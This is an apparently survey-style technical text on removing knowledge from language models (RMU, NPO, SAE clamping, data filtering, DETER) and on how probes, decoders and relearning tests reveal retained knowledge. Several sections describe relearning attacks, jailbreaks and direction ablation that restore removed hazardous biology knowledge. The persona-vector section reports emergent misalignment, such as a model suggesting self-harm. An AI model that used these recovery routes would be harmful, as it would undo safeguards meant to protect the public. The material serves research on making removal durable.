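The prediction loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Training lowers the total, which makes the forget text less probable while keeping the retain text probable. α sets the balance between these two effects. Without the retain term, the method is called gradient ascent.

The reversed term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of "1948" from 1% to 0.01% raises its prediction loss from 4.6 to 9.2, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can ruin the model. Ren and colleagues describe a popular alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), which weakens this pressure as the forget text becomes less probable than it was in the original model.

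Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on hidden states instead of predictions. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives its target as a random direction u of length 1, multiplied by a constant c. With h as the hidden state at a chosen layer,

loss = (distance from new h to c × u on forget text)² + α × (distance from new h to old h on retain text)²

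The first term pushes every hidden state on the forget text toward the same meaningless point, which leaves later layers with little usable information. The second term keeps the hidden states on other text where they were.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU, first described a version guided by a reading of the model's hidden states. The researchers subtracted the hidden state for "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject from the one for "You are a novice at" it, then trained the model to shift its hidden states in the resulting direction. RMU itself uses a random direction, which contains no information about how the model represents the subject. Users of RMU have to supply the right texts, but they don't have to find the knowledge in the model.

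The same paper provides WMDP, the standard test of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover material close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself, so that publishing them does not help an attacker.

### Switching off features

The most direct way to use a reading for removal is to find the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for an unwanted subject and set them to zero. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models with WMDP's biology questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they put each question's four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that a model always got right. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for the older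 model.

One feature in this model responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and only large negative values changed the answer. The feature's highest natural strength was about 11, and setting it to about −20 made the model give one of the wrong options a probability above 99%.

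If the feature had held the knowledge, setting it to zero should have been enough to remove that knowledge. Losing the fact should also have made the model unsure, but it became confident in a different answer. The intervention therefore looks more like steering the model away from an answer than removing what it knows.

In the newer model, Farrell and colleagues chose features that were often active in text about bioweapons but rarely in Wikipedia text, then clamped 10 to 50 of them to negative values. This lowered the model's score on the biology questions about as much as RMU did. Clamping hurt answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but it hurt the prediction of ordinary web text less.

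Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the directions of the chosen features mattered. In a control, they still used the SAE to decide when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of random features. This made unlearning much less effective in the newer model but not in the older one, where the SAE may have mainly determined when to apply a disruptive push. The researchers acknowledge that the weights still contain the knowledge, since the intervention doesn't change them in either case.

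*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the poor results to static clamping, which acts on any token where a chosen feature is active, whatever the rest of the text is about. It reports that SAE unlearning can be effective when the intervention depends on the context. The gain comes from using the SAE to better detect when to intervene. Researchers are still developing such methods, with *Neuralyzing the Trace* and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* both appearing in September 2026.

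### Losses on nearby topics

Unlearning can also remove too much. Developers often check for this with MMLU, a general exam whose subjects are mostly far from the removed topic. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built *RippleBench* to measure losses on topics closer to the removed one. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and had Claude write multiple-choice questions about the articles. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the closest articles included those on anthrax weapons and the anthrax bacterium. The full benchmark has 352,961 questions.

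Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. With every method, the model lost the most accuracy near the target topics, and with most methods the losses shrank with distance. Gradient difference was an exception and caused steep losses at every distance. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) did much less damage to distant topics. Its pattern of losses was nearly the same in four families of models, and RMU's was nearly the same in the two families where they tested it. A developer could therefore use tests on one model to estimate the side effects on another. They wouldn't need to read either model's internals, because a separate program measures the distances by comparing texts.

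The removal was also narrower than the WMDP scores suggest. The model lost much less accuracy on questions drawn from Wikipedia articles closely related to a target topic than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues think that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of changing the underlying concepts. Part of the gap could come from the questions themselves, since those drawn from Wikipedia may be easier or less hazardous than those written by biosecurity experts. RMU's developers also designed the method to work without training on the WMDP questions, so it can't simply have suppressed those exact questions.

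### What readings find after unlearning

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues searched the hidden states of unlearned models for the forgotten answers. They copied the model's output step, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every word, and attached the copy to an earlier layer as a decoder. They trained the decoder to produce the answers to 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the other 20%. Unlike a typical probe, which chooses between a few labels, the decoder can write out a whole answer.

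One question, based on a BBC news story, asked for the year of a party, which was 2005. After unlearning with NPO and two methods derived from it, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28 of the same models all produced 2005. The researchers also tested biology questions from WMDP and facts about invented authors. On all three sets, decoders generally recovered more of the unlearned material than the models gave in their answers.

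Reisizadeh and colleagues explain mathematically how a model can hide what its hidden states contain. Only differences between the words' scores affect the probabilities. If a direction raises every word's score by the same amount, moving the hidden state along it changes nothing that the model says. An answer stored along this direction would be invisible in the output, but a different decoder could still read it. For directions that come close to this, the researchers prove that

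information in the output ≤ ε² × (variance of the signal along the direction)

where ε measures how unequally the direction affects the scores. Making ε small hides the signal without shrinking it. The proof shows that hiding is possible, not that unlearning works this way.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, looked for the layers that unlearning changes. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B facts about 200 invented authors, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of those authors. The forgetting often didn't carry over between languages. After learning the facts in English, Qwen scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the two authors. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 90 points, but unlearning the same facts in German lowered it by only 17.

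The researchers then compared the hidden states for each question before and after unlearning. These remained similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones, as would happen if the model still retrieved the fact but no longer output it. But when the researchers plotted the hidden states along their two main directions of variation, the states for Chinese questions from before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10. Both analyses used only the last token of the prompt, where a new answer has to show up in the late layers whether or not the fact was removed. They could also miss changes at the author's name, where earlier work suggests that models retrieve facts.

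Steering gave clearer evidence that the facts were still there. Xiang and colleagues made a second copy of the model forget a different group of authors and recorded how its hidden states changed. Subtracting this change from the hidden states of the first unlearned model restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors had a much smaller effect. Because the change was recorded using other authors, subtracting it could not have supplied the answers, so they must have survived in the weights. The percentages are upper limits because the researchers tuned the steering on the forgotten questions. The models had also learned the facts in fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may behave differently.

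### Readings that succeed without the knowledge

Trained decoders provide weaker evidence than steering. A decoder trained on 80% of the answers may learn to guess some of the rest, for instance because several questions concern the same invented author. The tests were also small, with only 20 news questions left for evaluation. Even before unlearning, the model correctly answered only 27% of the questions about invented authors.

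Reisizadeh and colleagues report no comparison with a model that never saw the facts, which would be the natural control. Their theory has a similar gap. Each question has one right answer, so by their measure any hidden state that identifies the question contains information about the answer, even in a model that never learned the answer.

Work on image classifiers shows why it can matter to compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the material. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues made classifiers forget one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, then trained linear probes on the classifiers' last hidden layer. A probe correctly classified 94% of the pictures from that category in the original model and 92% in a model that had unlearned it by training on random labels. The probe still scored 77% in a model trained from scratch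 without the category, because features learned from the other nine categories were enough to tell the tenth apart. In a model unlearned with a version of gradient difference, the probe scored 67%, which is below that 77% and so does not by itself show that any knowledge of the category remained.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to distinguish passages that a language model had memorized, such as the opening of a software licence, from paraphrases of them. They tested the probe on a passage not used to train it. The probe detects whether the model has memorized a passage, not what the passage says. As a baseline, they measured how well a probe could separate two sets of paraphrases. The probe for memorized text beat this baseline by 32 percentage points in a trained model with 70 million parameters and by 19 points in a copy with random weights, so more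 than half of the apparent trace of memory was present without any training.

Another experiment by Rupa and Andy found a trace that does seem to come from memory. They trained a small model to recite nine invented secrets, then trained it to imitate a model that had never learned them. It stopped reciting the secrets, but a probe could still detect memorization with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% in the model it imitated.

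### Readings that fail although the knowledge remains

Probes can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, yet users can still extract the knowledge with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A developer who relied on the probes would wrongly conclude that RMU had removed the hazardous knowledge.

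Probes are a poor test of RMU because it trains the hidden states that they read to move toward a random vector on hazardous text. Farrell and colleagues describe an investigation by Arditi and Chughtai, who erased a single direction from an RMU model's hidden states and recovered a significant fraction of the original knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that the model works partly by detecting hazardous prompts and then adding a large vector that overwrites the rest of the hidden state. If so, a probe trained on these states would mostly pick up the added vector, while the weights could still contain the facts.

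The choice of decoder matters too. In the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, RMU looked better than NPO on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. The RMU model answered 31% correctly and the NPO model 43%, where guessing would give 25%. RMU had also done well against linear probes in earlier work. But decoders that could write free text extracted more from the RMU model than from the NPO model. This result also lacks a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, but it still shows that two ways of reading can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

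Even a probe that is wrong every time can show that information remains in a model. Rupa and Andy trained a model so that memorized passages and paraphrases would look the same along a probe's direction. They then fitted a new probe at the deepest layer, and it misclassified every passage held out of its training. An auditor who saw 0% accuracy might report that the trace of memorization was gone, but reversing the probe's answers would make it 100% accurate. They therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and 100% minus the accuracy.

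That correction can overstate how much knowledge remains, because with few passages the corrected score is often high by luck. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the best corrected score across five layers reached 93% in about one trial in 20. Holding out one passage at a time can also push a probe's score below chance. If the two classes have the same average over all the passages, any difference between them in the held-out passage is reversed in the passages used to train the probe. A score of 0%, corrected to 100%, is therefore not evidence that the knowledge was removed, nor is it conclusive evidence that the knowledge remains.

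Reading the weights directly would avoid these problems, but so far researchers can do this only in very simple networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognize logical conditions, such as whether inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on. Each condition leaves a visible pattern in the first layer's weights. The researchers used gradient ascent on one condition until the network no longer recognized it, but the pattern barely changed. Its cosine distance from the original was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. They also trained a network to imitate the original using only examples of the other conditions. In that network the distance was about 1, as expected if its weights did not contain the missing condition.

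Nobody can yet inspect a large language model's weights for a fact in this way. Deeb and Roger instead retrain an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and check whether the others come back.

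## Checking whether a change survives further training

Retraining can reveal knowledge that questions and probes miss. It can also teach the model facts, so if a removed fact returns, the tester has to rule out that the retraining itself taught it.

### Telling recovery from fresh teaching

Suppose a developer makes a model forget where the Space Needle is, and a tester then trains the model on a sentence that places it in Seattle. The model will answer "Seattle" again, but so would a model that had never heard of the tower and was given the same training. Some published tests have this problem. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made a 6-billion-parameter model forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code, then retrained it on the same set. One method lowered accuracy on the set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and retraining raised it to about 77%.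 The test did not include a model that had never seen the set, so nobody can tell how much of the gain was recovered knowledge and how much was new learning.

It is hard to judge whether a fact was removed from how quickly a model relearns it. A fact that returns after a few training steps was probably still there, but Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for how quickly a model should learn a fact it really lacks. Some methods also slow fine-tuning in general, which would look like better removal.

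Their solution, which resembles Guo and colleagues' test with athletes, has four steps.

1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

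If the held-out facts return, they must still have been in the weights before the retraining. This inference depends on the facts being independent, which Deeb and Roger checked using made-up birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on most of them and tested it on the rest. It got at most 31.2% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this small excess may be luck, because they tried several learning rates, tested after every pass through the data and kept the best score.

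The result of the test is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could help any model.

Results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) show how to interpret this number. The test used Llama-3.1-8B and questions about the years of 20th-century events, and the original model answered 68.4% correctly. The paper gives no score for the original model after retraining, so this example uses 68.4% in the denominator.

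| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | Recovery rate | Recovery above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 94% | 91% |
| A method designed to resist retraining | 25.9% | 30.9% | 45% | 14% |

The last column subtracts the 25% that guessing would give from both accuracies before dividing. This makes little difference for RMU, which pushes hidden states toward a random point. For the other method, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 37% on these questions, so most of the measured 45% is guessing and does not show that almost half of the knowledge survived.

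### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

In 2024, Deeb and Roger used this test on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They made each method as strong as they could without losing more than 5% of the model's accuracy on other material. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Retraining still recovered the dates of events when they applied RMU strongly enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, so the 5% limit does not explain the recovery.

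The methods looked more effective on the made-up birthdays, which the model had to learn in fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rate was under 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew almost all the birthdays, a model that had never seen them would have a rate of about 31%, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of that knowledge.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, while pretraining may present a fact many times in different contexts. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and the result depended on details. Retraining did recover the facts from an earlier version of the list, which accidentally gave a few names two different birthdays. Still, the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts matters because many unlearning studies use invented facts, which a model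 can only have learned in fine-tuning. Success on those facts may not carry over to the knowledge that developers most want to remove.

A low recovery rate is informative only if the test can detect hidden knowledge. To check this, Deeb and Roger trained some birthdays into the first half of the model's layers, then made the model unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. They also made the model keep other people's birthdays, so that it couldn't just refuse to discuss birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on the others.

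The test can still miss knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. A low recovery rate can also mean that the model is broken. Xu and colleagues found that after many removal requests in a row, some models lost both the knowledge targeted for removal and the knowledge they were supposed to keep, and retraining restored neither. A recovery rate therefore needs to come with a score for how well the model kept the knowledge that wasn't targeted.

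### Recovery from unrelated text

Removed knowledge can return even when the new training text is unrelated to it. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.3% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning and about 30% afterwards. When they fine-tuned the unlearned models on Wikipedia articles for 200 steps, the models treated with RMU and ELM returned to their original scores. The models could hardly have learned expert virology from so little encyclopedia text, which is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in their weights. The researchers' own method, K-FADE, withstood the Wikipedia text better but failed when the text came from biology papers.

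Unlearning can fail even if nobody attacks the model. For example, a company could undo it by accident when training the model further on its own documents.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of harmless text restores the most unlearned knowledge. In an earlier benchmark, text on the same topic had restored the most, but the sets of text differed in size, so models trained for one pass on the larger sets received more updates. When they gave every set the same number of training steps and took the best result for each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. Meaningless Latin filler restored about as much Harry Potter trivia as passages about Harry did.

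They then tested sentence structure directly. They made Llama 2 forget ten invented authors and tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of text:

- Same topic. These were other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born.
- Same structure. These asked for full names in the same way as the forgotten questions, but about different authors.

The same-structure questions restored the names much more effectively. After 50 unlearning steps with gradient ascent, they needed only a few updates, while the same-topic questions restored nothing. This is surprising because only the same-topic questions contained the forgotten names, so the same-structure questions could not have taught the model the answers.

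Yoon and colleagues also use structure to explain the earlier benchmark, which goes further than their evidence supports. They measure similarity by how many characters must be changed to turn one text into the other. The Latin filler scored 0.18 against the Harry Potter questions, and the passages about Harry scored 0.19. Both scores are low compared with the 0.45 for the same-structure questions in their own experiment. The filler's success suggests that further training on almost any text can weaken some removals, whatever the text's structure.

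### Why removed facts return together

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to a phrase like "The full name of the author is", which began all the answers they wanted the model to unlearn. Training against those answers made the phrase unlikely much faster than it did the names. Further training on any text that uses the phrase makes it likely again, and the model then gives the name.

Yoon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning. The model then forgot in fewer steps, and after 50 steps of unlearning, the same-structure questions no longer brought the names back. It also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on the authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 without the rewording. Rewording the questions needs no access to the model's internals, but the method was demonstrated mainly on fine-tuned facts,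 which may be easier to remove.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the hidden states. They ran the forget text through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded its MLP outputs and calculated their principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the outputs vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the outputs along the few dominant components that accounted for most of the variation, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were smaller but survived retraining better.

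A simplified model of training explains why:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps)

Here, the variance is that of the component, and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. Dominant components reflect what most of the forget text has in common, so retraining on any part of that text pushes the outputs back along them.

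Both studies suggest that unlearning often suppresses something the facts share instead of the facts themselves. This would explain why retraining on some of the removed facts recovers others.

Xiao and colleagues used their finding to make removal more durable. They began with MLP Breaking, a method that trains a model so that its MLP outputs on the forget text point in new directions. A modification from earlier research removes the dominant components from the weight updates. Their own modification removes the dominant components from the MLP outputs before the method compares the old outputs with the new ones. The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining.

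| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With dominant components removed from outputs | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With dominant components removed from updates | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

The earlier modification accounts for most of the effect, and using both leaves the model close to guessing, with almost no loss on a general exam. Removing random directions instead of the dominant ones gave 37.6% for cybersecurity and 29.7% for biology, no better than leaving the outputs alone. This supports the weak claim about read access, because information about the model's internal states helped make the change last, though the method did not involve finding any particular fact. The advantage over random directions is only three to six points, and the test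 sets are small. In biology, removing two components gave 36.7% after retraining and removing four gave 24.3%, which suggests that results vary considerably between settings.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

A developer who edits a fact usually wants to keep training the model for other purposes. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows results for 1,000 edits followed by fine-tuning on common-sense questions unrelated to the edited facts. An edit counted as successful only if the model produced the new answer itself.

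| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

How well edits survive fine-tuning depends on the editing method, the model and the type of fine-tuning. Training all the weights left MEMIT's edits to GPT-J almost untouched but destroyed most of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2. LoRA damaged the edits in every case listed. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit will last just because it lasted in another model.

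Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they rely on combinations of numbers that rarely occur in other text, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without penalty. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because plain gradient descent builds each update to a weight matrix from the keys that occur in the training text, which leaves the matrix's response to a combination that never occurs unchanged. The same isn't true of LoRA and modern training algorithms. Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers, so the subject's key may no longer match the one the edit was made for.

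When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model doesn't always return to its original answer. In one case, the original model said that a man had worked in Paris, and an edit changed the answer to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model said London.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that edited facts generally survived fine-tuning less well than unedited ones. They tested GPT-2 XL on 50 edited facts and 100 unedited facts that the model had known confidently. Editing lowered accuracy on the unedited facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed through four kinds of fine-tuning. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT lasted least well in three of the four, while MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the edits, nearly matched the unedited facts in those three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the edited facts, because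 only an edited answer has to compete with an old one that the model had learned well.

Knowing where an edit is can help protect it. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 and then fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th, and the edits survived as well as ordinary knowledge did. When they fine-tuned five layers at a time, edits degraded most when those layers were centred on the edited one. The developer knows the location from making the edit and doesn't have to read the model to find it.

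Cheng and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. In Llama 2, fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all the layers. But the result for fine-tuning all the layers, that 90.55% of edits survived after 1,000 edits, is identical to a figure they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, and their main results for Llama 2 are between 49% and 57%. Compared with those main results, fine-tuning only the unedited layers preserved slightly more edits, at 60.3%. That is still a large loss, perhaps because some of the unedited layers come before the edit and supply its keys.

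### Beliefs from synthetic documents

It is less clear how well beliefs implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) survive later training. Slocum and colleagues challenged the beliefs through prompts and conversations, which don't change the weights. The closest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether false documents could protect a model against learning hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite scientific texts to contain errors, and mixed these texts into the last stage of pretraining. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real material, but the researchers found no convincing benefit. Training on the false documents often raised scores on the biology questions, possibly by making the models better at guessing.

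This is weak evidence about SDF, because the model may never have acquired the false beliefs. Claude rewrote each text separately, without the shared description that Slocum and colleagues used, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the resulting texts lacked a coherent set of false claims. A proper test would implant a belief with Slocum and colleagues' method, check that it affected the model's answers to related questions, continue training on ordinary text and check again. The test should also include facts from pretraining for comparison, as Wen and Zhang's experiment did.

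### Knowledge the model never learned

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text after filtering out hazardous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

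Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a removal method that scrambles hidden states on harmful text. The filtered models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, while researchers can usually reverse other protections within several hundred steps. Any improvement in the filtered models comes from learning the material anew, so the experiment measures how long that learning takes. Even the unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable, answering only about 50% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly.

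Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested whether a model could be made harder to teach than one that had missed the material in training. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for harmful material and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on text without its most medical documents. At regular intervals during pretraining, they took a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made medical text less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well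 as a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Protection in the 1-billion-parameter model | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining (DETER) | 2.09 million |

DETER's model needed about 20 times as much text to relearn medicine as the model trained with filtering alone, up from three times for the smallest model. DETER had little effect on how well the model predicted general text but made it somewhat worse at biology. Since the filtered model had already missed most of the medical text, missing knowledge alone can't explain why DETER's model learned so much more slowly. The suppression must have made medicine harder to learn, which confirms that slow relearning is a poor measure of how much knowledge a method has removed.

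Every model eventually reached the target, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what DETER's model saw in pretraining. These token counts are far smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, mainly because the target here was predicting medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to expert questions. A model can get better at predicting papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs the facts to answer expert questions, and 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, is hardly enough to teach medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, so the trend with size needs confirming in larger models and other subjects.

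Both methods require someone to identify the unwanted text before or during pretraining, so they don't help with a false belief or a private detail that a developer discovers afterwards.

### Reapplying a removal

A developer who controls the weights may not need a change to survive further training if it is cheap to make again. McKinney and colleagues tested this by saving the difference that unlearning makes to the weights and adding it back after fine-tuning:

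new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This lowered scores on the hazardous biology questions again, even in models that had just been trained on the material the removal targeted. It worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. It takes one addition and doesn't require locating the knowledge again. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could do this before deploying each customer's version.

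The reply is a good one for that company, but the company would have to keep maintaining the removal. The knowledge returned after fine-tuning, so the original update had only suppressed it, and there is no reason to think the same update would remove it the second time. The main comparison also measured only accuracy on the biology questions, so it doesn't show whether the model keeps what it learned from the customer's fine-tuning. The company would have to test for both the unwanted knowledge and the customer's fine-tuning after every round of training. It could likewise redo and check weight edits whenever the model changes.

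None of this works for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain a downloaded copy and the developer cannot add the update back.

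## Using a reading to guide training

In steering and weight editing, researchers use a reading to decide what to change directly. They can also use a reading to guide training, which then determines how the weights change. They can use it to select training examples, to alter the hidden states or the loss during training, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Most of these experiments try to control general tendencies, such as malice or making things up, rather than single facts.

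### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have broad side effects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors to predict and prevent such changes. A persona vector is a mean difference for a character trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the steps for "evil":

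1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful.
2. Another language model checks the answers, and the researchers keep only the questions where both instructions worked.
3. The researchers average the hidden states over each answer at one layer, then subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

Researchers can use the vector to flag training data. Chen and colleagues scored each example by how much further its response lay along the vector than the model's own response to the same prompt. A dataset's average score predicted how much training on it would strengthen the trait. Even after a language model had filtered out the examples that openly showed the trait, training on the remaining high-scoring ones still strengthened it, so the scores picked up something that a check of the text had missed.

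The other use, preventative steering, adds the evil vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning. This sounds backwards, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it spares the model from having to shift in that direction to fit the data. In a simplified model,

shift the weights learn = shift the data call for − push during training

If fitting the data takes a shift of 3 toward evil and the push supplies all 3, the weights learn none of it, and the model lacks the trait once the push stops. A push of 2 away from evil would make the weights learn a shift of 5. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes an experiment that fits this prediction. Pushing a model away from a misaligned persona during training raised its broad misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it.

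Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with methods that don't read hidden states. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers about one subject (code, law, medicine or security), then tested it on general questions and on that subject. The table shows averages over the four subjects.

| Training method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject |
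|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Adding 5% harmless examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Adding 5% harmless examples, chosen by score | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| Instruction to be evil during training | 11.5% | 34.6% |

The score in the fourth row measures how much better an aligned model predicts an example than deliberately misaligned models do. It requires only output probabilities, and it worked almost as well as the persona vector. It was also more selective than preventative steering, which kept the model from learning much of the narrow task too. That task was harmful here, but a method that blocks more than its target could also block something useful. Each result comes from a single run, and the main comparison doesn't include a random vector.

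Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. This is probably because the model had to learn from its own attempts, which the vector disrupted. Mixing in harmless examples did not hurt learning.

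The benefit of preventative steering remains after the steering stops, but it may not hold in every context. A related method, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tells the model to be evil during training and drops the instruction afterwards, which reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) then found that a version of GPT-4.1 trained this way on insecure code still gave misaligned answers under some other instructions, including harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Preventative steering relies on the same principle, so it also needs to be tested under a range of instructions.

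### Removing or penalizing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops training from using an unwanted concept at all.

1. Find candidate directions, either with an SAE or from the main ways in which hidden states vary.
2. Read the texts where each direction is strongest, and choose the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
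3. During fine-tuning, subtract the part of every hidden state that lies along those directions, as in the erasure experiments on BERT.
4. After fine-tuning, run the model without the subtraction.

The subtraction cancels anything the weights add along a chosen direction, so the model cannot fit the data better by adding more. Casademunt and colleagues reported that this method cut misaligned answers about tenfold in models trained on insecure code, without changing the data or making the models worse at the coding task. With this method, someone still has to recognize the unwanted concept. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes finding the direction from the weight changes that LoRA makes, which would remove the need for labels.

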